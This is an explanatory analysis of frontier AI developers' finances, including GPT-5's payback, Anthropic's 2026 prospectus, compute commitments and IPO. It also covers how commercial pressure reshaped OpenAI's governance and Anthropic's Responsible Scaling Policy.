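*AI Models Are the New Rebar* cites Epoch AI research that found the price of a given level of AI performance falls by a median factor of 50 a year, with a range from 9 to 900 depending on the task. This need not ruin the developer, because customers may respond by using far more AI and running a model gets cheaper too. But a company that keeps selling an old model at the old price will soon lose its customers. Epoch AI also found that the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card match a frontier model's performance within about a year, so a developer can't rely on income from model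 C for long.

Leaving out experiments does the most damage, though Amodei's example avoids the problem if the $100 million is meant to include them.

### Did GPT-5 pay for itself?

Sevilla and colleagues tested the argument on GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 and replaced with GPT-5.2 in December. OpenAI doesn't report revenue for individual models, so the researchers counted all the company's revenue from those four months, including sales of ChatGPT subscriptions and older models.

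OpenAI's revenue was an estimated $6 billion, and running its models cost an estimated $4 billion. This left a gross profit of about $2 billion, a margin of around 30%, with a plausible range of 25% to 45%. Staff who ran the products cost about $1 billion more, sales and marketing $0.5 billion, and offices and lawyers $0.2 billion. After these costs, OpenAI roughly broke even, with a best guess slightly below zero. It also owed Microsoft a share of revenue, reportedly about 20%, which would have pushed it into a loss.

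None of this includes the cost of developing GPT-5. Research can't be cleanly divided between models, so Sevilla and colleagues counted only what OpenAI spent between the release of its o3 model in April and GPT-5's release in August. That was about $5 billion, two and a half times the gross profit.

The choice of months could understate GPT-5's research costs, since earlier work on reasoning models also went into it, or overstate them, since some of the research will help later models. When the researchers added GPT-5.2 and its first three months of sales, gross profit rose to about $4 billion and research spending to over $7 billion. They thought another three months of sales might close the gap. GPT-5's main problem seems to have been its short life, which was partly due to competition. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months.

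The leaked accounts, which appeared after this analysis, make the result look worse. They put OpenAI's research and development spending for 2025 at $19.2 billion, compared with the $15 billion estimated by Sevilla and colleagues. Scaling up the Sevilla estimate for April to August in proportion gives about $6.7 billion of spending. The accounts also imply a higher gross margin of about 43%, but that would raise gross profit for the four months only to $2.6 billion.

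In Amodei's example, a model earns money in the year after its training, so it is fairer to him to compare research spending with the next year's gross profit. OpenAI spent $7.8 billion on research and development in 2024 and made a gross profit of $5.6 billion in 2025, so customers paid back about 71%. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on compute in 2024. In December 2025 it was projecting a gross margin of around 40%, which on 2025 revenue is a gross profit of about $1.8 billion, or 75% of the compute spending. The true share may be higher because some of the 2024 compute served customers, but including researchers' salaries would lower it.

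Amodei's argument therefore comes fairly close to describing both companies, if what customers paid is compared with the previous year's research spending. Customers in 2025 nearly paid for the research of 2024. But OpenAI's research spending had grown almost two and a half times by 2025, and someone else had to pay for the increase.

### Investments that return as cloud spending

Much of the money for training came from companies that sold compute to the developers. Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of a developer's shares, and the developer spends all $10 billion on renting its servers. If providing the servers costs the cloud company $6 billion, it has in effect bought the shares for $6 billion. It can also report $10 billion of cloud revenue, although the money was originally its own.

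These deals provide real computing, on chips that someone had to buy, though they are sometimes described as money going round in a circle. The cloud company pays partly in server time at its own prices, so it is hard to tell how good a deal the developer got without knowing what a cash buyer would have paid.

OpenAI's expenses to Microsoft in 2025 were $17.2 billion, about half of all its costs. Of this, $10.6 billion was for research and development and $6 billion was for delivering products. The total is larger than Microsoft's $1 billion investment of 2019 and its $10 billion deal of 2023 combined, so by 2025 OpenAI was passing on money from its other investors and its customers as well as returning Microsoft's own.

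Anthropic's funding looks more circular, because Amazon and Google both invested in it and sold it compute. Anthropic spent about $10.2 billion on compute from 2023 to 2025, and the two companies had agreed to invest up to $10.3 billion ($8 billion from Amazon and up to $2.3 billion from Google). Their investments could have paid for nearly all of its training and inference in those years, although they did not supply all of the compute and Anthropic could also have used money from other investors.

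Some investors were also customers. In 2025, SoftBank, a Japanese technology group and one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, paid OpenAI $867 million, and Microsoft, another investor, paid it $303 million. If all of this was revenue, the two supplied 9% of OpenAI's revenue that year. They may have wanted the products, but a shareholder's purchase is weaker evidence of demand than a purchase by a customer with no stake in the company.

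Sales through a cloud company's marketplace are different because the final customer is usually not the cloud company itself. According to EconoTimes, these sales made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and 48% in the first half of 2026. They brought in money from outside customers, but made Anthropic more dependent on Amazon, Google and Microsoft to reach its customers.

Rijo reports that by 2026 Broadcom, which supplies Google-designed chips, was lending Anthropic the money to use them through notes worth $42 billion. The notes carry 9% interest, which is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. At that rate, a debt grows by about half in five years. Anthropic has to repay the loan from later revenue or investment, so it is not yet settled whether customers or investors will pay for the chips.

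### Revenue as evidence for investors

A dollar of revenue can pay for a dollar of compute, but it can also help a company raise much more than a dollar if investors take it as a sign of growth. In Anthropic's May 2026 funding round, investors valued the company at 20.5 times its run-rate revenue, which is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year (AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*). At that multiple, each extra dollar of run-rate revenue added about $20 to the company's value, and selling 5% of the company would raise about another dollar for every dollar of run-rate revenue.

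A fast-growing company's run-rate revenue is higher than the revenue in its accounts. InterCapital puts Anthropic's run-rate revenue at $1 billion at the end of 2024 and $9 billion at the end of 2025, while its actual revenue for those years was $386 million and $4.6 billion. Both measures are valid, but run-rate revenue is more useful for estimating how big the company will soon be.

Investors knew that they were paying for losses. According to Fortune, Anthropic told them in 2025 that it expected to spend $2.8 billion more cash that year than it took in, and to break even in 2028. Investors often back companies on these terms in fast-growing industries. Sevilla and colleagues compare AI developers with the taxi company Uber, which built up a deficit of $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year in 2023. OpenAI had operating losses of nearly that much in two years.

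The timing suggests that revenue helped Anthropic attract investment. Anthropic raised about $1 billion before Claude went on sale and about $29 billion in the following three years. It then raised $110.8 billion in six months, after its revenue had grown twelvefold in a year. Revenue can't explain all of this increase, because the models also improved a great deal over this time and investors became keener on AI in general. Google's contract is more direct evidence, since it lets Google make part of its funding depend on Anthropic's sales.

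A research-only developer could have shown investors that its models were improving, as OpenAI did with Microsoft in 2019, but not that people would pay for them. That would probably have kept it from raising tens of billions of dollars, because investors at that scale need to believe in very large profits later. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) points out that customers' total spending has to keep rising for investors to get their money back.

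Depending on growth in this way makes a developer vulnerable to losing large customers. Nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came from two customers, and the company warned in its draft prospectus that many of its largest customers had no long-term contracts and could stop spending. If a large customer left, Anthropic would lose the sales and find it harder to raise the much larger sums paying for its next model.

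## What the 2026 accounts show about revenue and compute

Anthropic's revenue overtook its compute bill in the first half of 2026. The figures come from the prospectus the company filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, and from a 2 November amendment that added the third quarter. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) calls the prospectus the first largely audited look at the finances of a leading AI company. The annual accounts are audited, but the 2026 results are not.

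### Revenue overtakes compute

The table's figures come from the filings, as reported by the research firm Sacra, by Strauss and O'Reilly, and by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The compute figures for the first two quarters are approximate because they are calculated from growth rates.

| Billions of dollars, 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | First half | Third quarter | Nine months |
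|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 16.3 | 17.0 | 33.2 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 8.9 | 9.9 | 18.8 |
| Left for everything else | 1.3 | 6.0 | 7.3 | 7.1 | 14.4 |
| Other operating costs | 3.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 7.7 | 15.7 |
| Operating result | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.7 | −0.6 | −1.3 |
| Cash from operations | | | 3.9 | 2.7 | 6.6 |

Anthropic had $7.3 billion of its first-half revenue left after paying for compute. Salaries, marketing and other costs came to $8.0 billion, so it made an operating loss of about $0.7 billion. Revenue covered 96% of its operating costs in those six months, compared with about 36% in 2025.

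About $2.3 billion of Anthropic's first-half costs were non-cash, made up of shares paid to staff and gifts to charity. Excluding those costs, it made a profit of $1.6 billion, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash, whereas they had used $1.5 billion in the first half of 2025.

Some of that cash came indirectly from investors. Over nine months, Anthropic earned $2.4 billion in interest on its cash and investments, more than a third of the $6.6 billion its operations brought in. Investors had supplied most of the money earning that interest, and the company had not yet spent it. Without the interest, its operations would still have brought in about $4 billion.

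In the third quarter, Anthropic's compute costs rose 77% while its revenue rose 47%, and it returned to an operating loss. It blamed the loss on $5.0 billion of compute rented under short-term commitments and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. The short-term compute, it said, "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. If that compute had been 12% cheaper, Anthropic would have broken even.

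Anthropic usually orders compute 12 to 18 months ahead. For the summer of 2026, that would have meant ordering between January and September 2025, when its revenue was $1.4 billion a quarter or less. Ordering enough for a company twelve times that size would have taken remarkable confidence, and by 2026 Anthropic had ordered too little. Strauss and O'Reilly compare the problem of ordering ahead to that of an airline, which must start making lease payments when its planes arrive, whether or not anyone buys the seats.

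### Training and serving customers

The compute figures in the table combine training, experiments and inference. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference. The total is within 10% of the $7.3 billion in the leaked draft of the prospectus, so the split is probably about right.

In 2025, Anthropic spent about 60 cents of every dollar of revenue on inference. The share must have been lower in the first half of 2026, because at the 2025 rate inference would have cost $9.8 billion, more than Anthropic's entire compute bill. Even if the whole bill went to inference and none to training, inference took at most 55 cents of each dollar of revenue in that half, and at most 48 cents in the second quarter.

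If research compute spending continued at its 2025 pace, inference took about 42 cents of each dollar of sales. Anthropic very likely spent more than that on research, which would put inference below 42 cents. Each dollar of sales therefore left more for research than it had a year earlier, and total sales were much higher.

### The $80.7 billion net loss

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, one of the largest half-year losses any company has recorded. Of this, $72.4 billion was an accounting charge from convertible notes, which are loans that later turn into shares. The same kind of charge inflated its 2025 loss.

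Suppose a company worth $100 billion borrows $1 billion from an investor through a note that will convert into 1% of its shares. If investors later value the company at $250 billion, those shares are worth $2.5 billion. The company then reports a $1.5 billion loss without paying out anything.

This happened to Anthropic on a much larger scale. Investors valued it at $380 billion in February and $965 billion in May. The operating loss made up less than 1% of the net loss, and the remaining $7.7 billion or so also came from outside the company's operations. In the third quarter, similar charges accounted for $21.9 billion of a $23.3 billion net loss.

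The charge reflects a real cost to the older shareholders, who own a smaller part of the company because the noteholders got their shares cheaply. But it is unrelated to whether revenue from customers can cover the cost of compute.

### How much investor money Anthropic has used

Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026. At the end of September, it held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, or $131.9 billion in all. If it raised nothing in between, it had used up about $9 billion of investors' money since its founding.

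Anthropic had already used about $10 billion of investors' money by the end of 2025, so it used none overall in the first nine months of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, makes a similar comparison and concludes that the company "has spent very little money". Sacra puts the total raised lower, at $125 billion to $130 billion. That would mean Anthropic held more money than investors had ever given it, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier losses.

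Anthropic raised $110.8 billion in six months during which its operations produced cash. It needed the money, or at least wanted it, to back up its promises to pay future bills, since it could cover its current ones without it.

### What the commitments include

Anthropic has agreed to buy or lease about $895.4 billion of goods and services, nearly all of it compute and infrastructure. It left this total blank in October, and early readers disagreed about it. The title of Tully's article gives $441 billion, while Mowshowitz and Parekh both put the total at about $800 billion. Tully's figure may be lower because it counts only what Anthropic owes by the end of 2030, which is close to $441 billion, or for another reason, such as leaving out certain leases.

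The breakdown below is from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The rows overlap, so they do not add up to the total.

| Compute commitments | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Total | 895.4 |
| Due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026 | 69.8 |
| Due by the end of 2030, including those 12 months | 447.5 |
| Due later, nearly all of it by 2045 | 447.9 |
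| Contracts with termination rights or conditions still to meet | 213.8 |
| Expected payments under contracts with no fixed amount, outside the total | 150 to 175 |

The total is about $682 billion without the contracts that can be cancelled or may never begin. The full total plus the contracts with no fixed amount comes to more than $1 trillion. The smaller figure is better for judging how much trouble Anthropic would be in if demand fell, and the larger one for judging how much compute it expects to use.

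Three suppliers account for a large part of the commitments. Anthropic has promised at least $121.3 billion to Google's cloud business and $110 billion to Amazon's, and it has agreed to lease $161 billion of equipment through Broadcom. It also rents capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can end that deal with 90 days' notice.

Some of the long-term contracts are take-or-pay, meaning Anthropic has to pay for a minimum amount of capacity even if it doesn't use it. The company says it needs the compute to do research, develop models, serve customers and use Claude internally. It also warns that the spending may not increase revenue.

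### How much revenue the commitments require

In the 12 months after September 2026, Anthropic owes $69.8 billion under these contracts. Its other costs, excluding share-based pay and the donation charge, were running at about $18 billion a year in the third quarter. It would therefore need around $88 billion of revenue to cover both. Third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. Sacra estimates that run-rate revenue had reached $80 billion by the end of October, so a little more growth would be enough.

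The following years are harder to pay for, with about $378 billion due between October 2027 and the end of 2030, or $116 billion a year. Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on compute in the third quarter. At that share, it would need $200 billion in annual revenue to cover these payments. If it could afford to spend 80%, it would need $145 billion.

Williams (2026) likewise thinks, in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, that annual revenue has to grow to hundreds of billions of dollars for Anthropic to recoup its spending. The requirement may be higher, because these sums leave out compute that Anthropic has yet to order, and Mowshowitz expects the company to need more than it has contracted for.

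Revenue of $200 billion a year is $50 billion a quarter, about three times Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. How long Anthropic would take to reach that level depends heavily on its growth rate.

| Growth per quarter | First quarter with revenue of $50 billion |
|---|---|
| 47%, as in the third quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2027 |
| 20% | First quarter of 2028 |
| 10% | Third quarter of 2029 |
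| 5% | Second quarter of 2032 |

If Anthropic's revenue grew by about 20% a quarter, the company would have the money for its compute roughly when it needed it. At 10%, it would spend nearly two years paying for more compute than its revenue could comfortably support.

### Slowing growth

Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Sacra's estimates suggest that growth slowed further, with run-rate revenue rising from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October, about 23% in three months. That is still slightly above the 20% in the table, but companies usually find such a rate harder to sustain as they get bigger.

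Price cuts caused part of the slowdown in Anthropic's growth. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that contractual discounts and lower prices on new models reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, growth would have been about 52%, so most of the slowdown had other causes.

Williams raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products, including its programming tool Claude Code, is close to saturation. Mowshowitz's more hopeful explanation is that customers disliked several of that year's Claude models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra, and that summer may be a slow season. On this view, growth would probably pick up again in the fourth quarter.

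Saturation is hard to believe, at least as of September, because existing customers were paying about nine times as much as a year earlier. But Mowshowitz's explanation still leaves some risk for a company with contracts running to 2045. If a few disappointing models can slow growth that much, Anthropic has to keep releasing models that customers prefer, year after year, to pay for compute it has already ordered.

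### Fixed costs and customers who can leave

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic has to pay its suppliers while its customers can leave at any time. At the end of September, it had $13.8 billion in contracted revenue not yet earned. That was about a fifth of what it owed for the next 12 months and less than 2% of its total commitments. Customers who paid by usage supplied 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

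Anthropic can lose customers when it competes with them. Spellbook, a company that helps lawyers review contracts, moved much of its spending on AI models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, according to a Forbes report cited by Sacra. Five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Enforcing its rules could also reduce Anthropic's sales, because 5% to 7% of revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking those rules. That is about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion over nine months, more than its operating loss.

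Anthropic has several ways to limit the damage. The contracts with termination rights or unmet conditions would let it cut back somewhat. Long-term capacity should also lower its costs, because it can replace the expensive short-term compute that pushed it into a loss in the third quarter. Anthropic might also be able to rent out spare capacity, if its contracts allow this. But if demand for Claude collapsed because people wanted less AI in general, other developers would probably have spare chips too.

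Its largest protection is its cash. Williams notes that only two non-bank companies, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, had larger reserves at the end of June.

### The November share sale

Anthropic added to those reserves on 19 November 2026, when its shares began trading on Nasdaq. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, a record for an initial public offering. The previous record was the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June.

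Two days earlier, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) had given an expected price of $70 to $78 a share. Under those terms, the company would sell 97% of the shares and existing holders the rest, so nearly all the money would go to Anthropic. Buyers got little say in how the company is run, because the founders and a separate trust hold most of the power.

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, briefly giving the company a value of more than $2 trillion. They closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). If Anthropic had sold its shares at the closing price, it would have raised about $14 billion more, which is more than it spent on compute in the third quarter.

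The sale raised slightly more than the $69.8 billion that Anthropic owes for compute and other commitments over the next year. Together with what Anthropic already held, the proceeds brought its total to roughly $210 billion, a little under half of what it must pay by the end of 2030. The rest will have to come from customers, lenders or further share sales.

The table roughly estimates how much protection this provides. It assumes that revenue stops growing, that Anthropic ends none of its contracts, that payments after the first year are spread evenly, and that other cash costs stay at about $18 billion a year.

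| Revenue from October 2026 onwards | Cash available | When the money runs out |
|---|---|---|
| $68 billion a year, as in the third quarter | $132 billion, without the share sale | Middle of 2029 |
| $68 billion a year | $210 billion, with the share sale | Middle of 2030 |
| $34 billion a year | $210 billion, with the share sale | Spring of 2029 |

The share sale therefore gives Anthropic about another year if growth stops. Even if the company lost half its revenue at once, it would have more than two years to renegotiate its contracts or find another source of money. In practice, trouble would start sooner, because a falling share price would make it harder to raise capital and to pay staff in shares. But although the commitments total $895.4 billion, they do not look likely to bankrupt the company quickly.

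### What the accounts leave out

Strauss and O'Reilly accept that the operating business looks far better than the net loss indicates, but they argue that investors still can't judge whether the compute will earn a return. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The prospectus doesn't disclose how much Anthropic earns through each company or how much it pays each one. When Strauss and O'Reilly wrote in early November, Anthropic also hadn't filed its contracts to buy computing power from these companies.

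Strauss and O'Reilly also want figures for tokens, the pieces of text or other data that a model processes and Anthropic charges for. Without the number of tokens and the cost of each, outsiders can't tell whether revenue is growing because customers use Claude more or because they pay more for the same use. They also can't tell how much of the compute Anthropic has contracted for is in service. American regulators require oil producers to report how much they produce, the price they get and what each barrel costs. Strauss and O'Reilly think AI developers should do the same, using a common definition of a token.

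Anthropic's profits will also become harder to interpret as it leases more equipment. When it rents computing from a cloud company, it records the expense as the capacity becomes available. Under its five-year leases through Broadcom, it spreads the cost of the equipment over time, much as if it had bought the equipment. All $161 billion spread evenly over five years would be $32 billion a year, about four-fifths of the annualized third-quarter compute bill.

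Spreading the cost is reasonable if the equipment stays useful for all five years. If better chips make it outdated after three, Anthropic will still be paying for it in the fourth and fifth years, and its earlier profits will have been overstated. Some payments on such leases may also count as financing instead of operating costs, which would make cash from operations look better than it did under the old contracts.

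Anthropic's adjusted profit of $2.5 billion in the third quarter, or 15% of revenue, calls for similar caution because it leaves out share-based pay. The adjusted figure helps show whether Anthropic can pay its suppliers, but share-based pay is still a cost to shareholders.

These objections don't change the main finding about 2026. Anthropic's accounts record $18.8 billion for the compute it used over nine months of that year, and customers paid $33.2 billion. The accounting problems mostly concern how profitable the company will be once the leased equipment arrives.

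### OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI is still privately held and has not published accounts like Anthropic's, so its 2026 finances are much less certain. Parekh expects it to list its shares in 2027.

OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, slightly more than Anthropic raised in the first half of the year. Wealth Professional's *Anthropic chases a record US$2 trillion debut on Wall Street* reports that the round valued OpenAI at $852 billion, but also quotes a figure of $730 billion from the New York Times. The difference is exactly $122 billion, so the lower figure probably leaves out the new money.

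Early in 2026, OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion that year, about eleven times Anthropic's operating loss for the first nine months, and planned to spend about $50 billion on compute. If both figures hold, OpenAI needs at least $36 billion of revenue, nearly three times what it earned in 2025, and more to pay its staff. But the two figures come from different sources and may count different things, so this is only a rough estimate.

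Anthropic earned $17.0 billion in the third quarter, more than OpenAI did in all of 2025, but the two companies may not count revenue in the same way. City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up* reports that Anthropic is understood to record some sales through cloud companies at the full price, while OpenAI records certain sales after the cloud company has taken its share. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, the first method gives revenue of $100 and a cost of $20, and the second gives revenue of $80, so the profit is the same under both.

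If cloud companies kept a fifth of all such sales, switching to the second method would cut Anthropic's nine-month revenue by about $3 billion, or 9%. That would narrow its lead over OpenAI's 2025 figures but not eliminate it.

OpenAI also has to serve ChatGPT's free users, a cost Anthropic largely avoids. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by August 2026. Until OpenAI earns money from its free users, its investors and paying customers have to cover the compute those users consume as well as the company's research.

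## What commercial pressure did to the developers' own limits, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic had both set limits on themselves so that investors and customers would not decide how fast they built AI. OpenAI had put a nonprofit board in charge and capped investors' profits. Anthropic had promised to hold back models until their safeguards were ready, and had given a trust the power to choose directors. By the end of 2026, OpenAI had removed its cap and Anthropic had withdrawn its promise. Both companies were growing fast when they made these changes, but that alone doesn't show that commercial pressure caused them.

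### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman as chief executive. They were Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave almost no details. The board did not need the investors' consent, and Microsoft learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did.

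Within three days Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Greg Brockman and any staff who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. By 22 November OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors.

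Investors had no vote on Altman's dismissal, but Microsoft could have made it pointless by rebuilding much of OpenAI in-house, since it had a licence to the models and owned the servers they ran on. Employees also had money at stake. They were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, around three times its value early that year, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Many probably also signed the letter calling for Altman's return out of loyalty to him or anger at the board's silence, and nobody knows how many would have signed without the shares.

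Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, reportedly told Toner that the directors had violated their duties. Toner reportedly replied that even the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. Her answer was a defensible reading of the 2019 structure, but it was unlikely to persuade people who had shares to sell.

Commercial pressure therefore helps explain why Altman returned, but not why the board dismissed him. A law firm that OpenAI hired to investigate concluded in 2024 that the board dismissed him because of a breakdown in trust, not because of product safety, the pace of development or finances. Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes. Neither account describes the board as trying to block a particular product.

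In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured so far to a team working on how to control very capable AI, but the team broke up in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had led it with Sutskever, resigned and said that the team had struggled for compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His disagreement with management may have affected his account, and OpenAI has not published figures showing where the compute went.

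### The end of the profit cap

OpenAI had planned to loosen its profit cap before deciding to remove it. The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. By 2038 it would have passed 1,000 times the amount invested, the level critics had worried about in 2019.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the company into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. It said that investors, at this scale of capital, "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". The nonprofit would have kept a stake but lost control. Investors in two funding rounds could reportedly take back or withhold $26.6 billion if OpenAI did not restructure in time.

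Altman gave a different reason in May 2025, writing that the capped structure had made sense when one developer might dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". Presumably he meant that competition would hold down each company's profits, so the nonprofit would give up less by losing its claim to profits above the cap. But if profits stayed modest, the cap would rarely have applied, and investors would have had little reason to want it removed.

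The cap was probably about to limit the profits of newer investors, whose returns were apparently capped at a single-digit multiple of their investment. Investors valued the company at about $29 billion in early 2023 and $852 billion in March 2026, so someone who bought in at the lower valuation would have reached such a cap well before March 2026. Without a cap, investors keep all the profit on their shares, and the nonprofit depends on its own shares, which made up about 26% of the company after the restructuring.

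The nonprofit kept more control than OpenAI had first proposed. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, could have blocked the restructuring, and former employees and civil society groups campaigned against it. Under the final terms of October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. The company's directors must consider only the mission when they decide questions of safety and security.

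Nearly the same people sit on both boards, however, which makes one less likely to overrule the other. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board. The events of 2023 also showed that a legal right to remove the chief executive may have little force if the staff can leave with him.

The evidence that money drove this change is unusually direct. OpenAI itself cited what investors needed, and some investors reportedly had contracts to enforce it. State officials are responsible for much of the control the nonprofit still has.

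### Anthropic's promise to hold back models

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm until it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If a model could help someone make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to improve its protection against misuse and theft, and it would pause if it couldn't do so in time.

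The policy had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic activated a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. In its explanation of the 2026 revision, Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to build these safeguards.

The table below shows how the promise changed. It draws on Anthropic's version history (2026) and Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI.

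| Date | Version | Change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1.0 | Promise to pause if safeguards are late, with an exception for an "extreme emergency" |
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Wider exception: Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival reaches the same threshold without equivalent ones |
| May 2025 | 2.2 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | Promise to pause dropped; several requirements become recommendations for the whole industry |
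| April 2026 | 3.1 | Anthropic states that it remains free to pause |

The May 2025 change, which Anthropic called minor, narrowed a standard that the company activated that same month. The timing suggests that Anthropic adjusted the standard to what it could deliver, but no public evidence shows whether a launch date was the reason.

The February 2026 revision was much bigger. On 10 February Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but that it was becoming hard to be sure. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to explain how it had made the risk of a model pursuing bad goals acceptably low. Two weeks later Anthropic removed both the threshold and the requirement. It did publish a report on sabotage risks from Opus 4.6, so it had not stopped examining the problem.

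Anthropic gave several reasons for the revision. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had acted slowly, and some later safeguards, such as security against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company alone. According to Williams and Freund, the main reason was that a developer that paused alone would fall behind less careful ones. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

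The old policy had also given Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because it might then have to pay for expensive safeguards or pause. That problem was real, but a company could also have responded by letting outsiders decide when a model had crossed a threshold.

Holden Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic after leaving Open Philanthropy, led the rewrite. In his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he says he had pushed for the change for about a year. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky was not at the company when it made the commitments.

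In the LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's post, one critic said Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, unlike any vaguer promise about not advancing the frontier. So people who already felt misled about Claude 3 were told to rely on this policy, and two years later Anthropic dropped the part they cared about most. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who promised what. Another commenter noted that Karnofsky has a financial interest because he is married to Daniela Amodei.

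Anthropic's statements tie the change to competition, but not to revenue or investors. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks the announcement was meant to show that "they're open for business". No internal document so far supports this interpretation, but competition and revenue are hard to separate at a company whose customers can switch to a better model at any time. Williams and Freund had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, so they saw the change as a smaller loss than other critics did. They welcomed the new public risk reports and safety goals, but noted that Anthropic still mostly assesses its own work.

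Within a year, the revision affected what Anthropic had to do. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met the new policy's threshold for AI research, which concerns AI doubling the pace of progress, based on what it expected from future models. Even at a lower threshold, the old policy had required a case that the risks were acceptable, whereas the new one requires Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals in its public safety roadmap, which it does not treat as hard commitments.

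### Who can stop a release at Anthropic

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 so that people with no financial stake in the company would choose some of its directors. The trustees could choose one of five directors at first, and three later, as time passed or the company raised more money, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. So raising money could strengthen this limit, at least formally.

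For its November 2026 listing, Anthropic added a special share that gives the seven founders together 50.1% of the vote on most matters. The table shows who has power over a release. It draws on the prospectus, *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), and *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

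| Who | Power over a release | Limits on that power |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead | The board can replace the chief executive |
| Board | Oversees management; must approve the risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on rivals posing similar risks | The trustees elect most directors and the founders' share normally decides the rest |
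| Trustees | Must approve the same reports; can ask for outside review | No authority over daily management or strategy |
| Founders | No direct power, but 50.1% of the general vote | The share lapses if fewer than three founders remain in their holding company for 90 days |
| Public shareholders | None in practice | At most 49.9% of the general vote |

Dario Amodei helps decide on a release as chief executive, sits on the board that oversees the decision, and shares the controlling vote as a founder. The trustees are the main check on him, but in most cases they can stop a release only by replacing directors, who would then have to overrule or replace him. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

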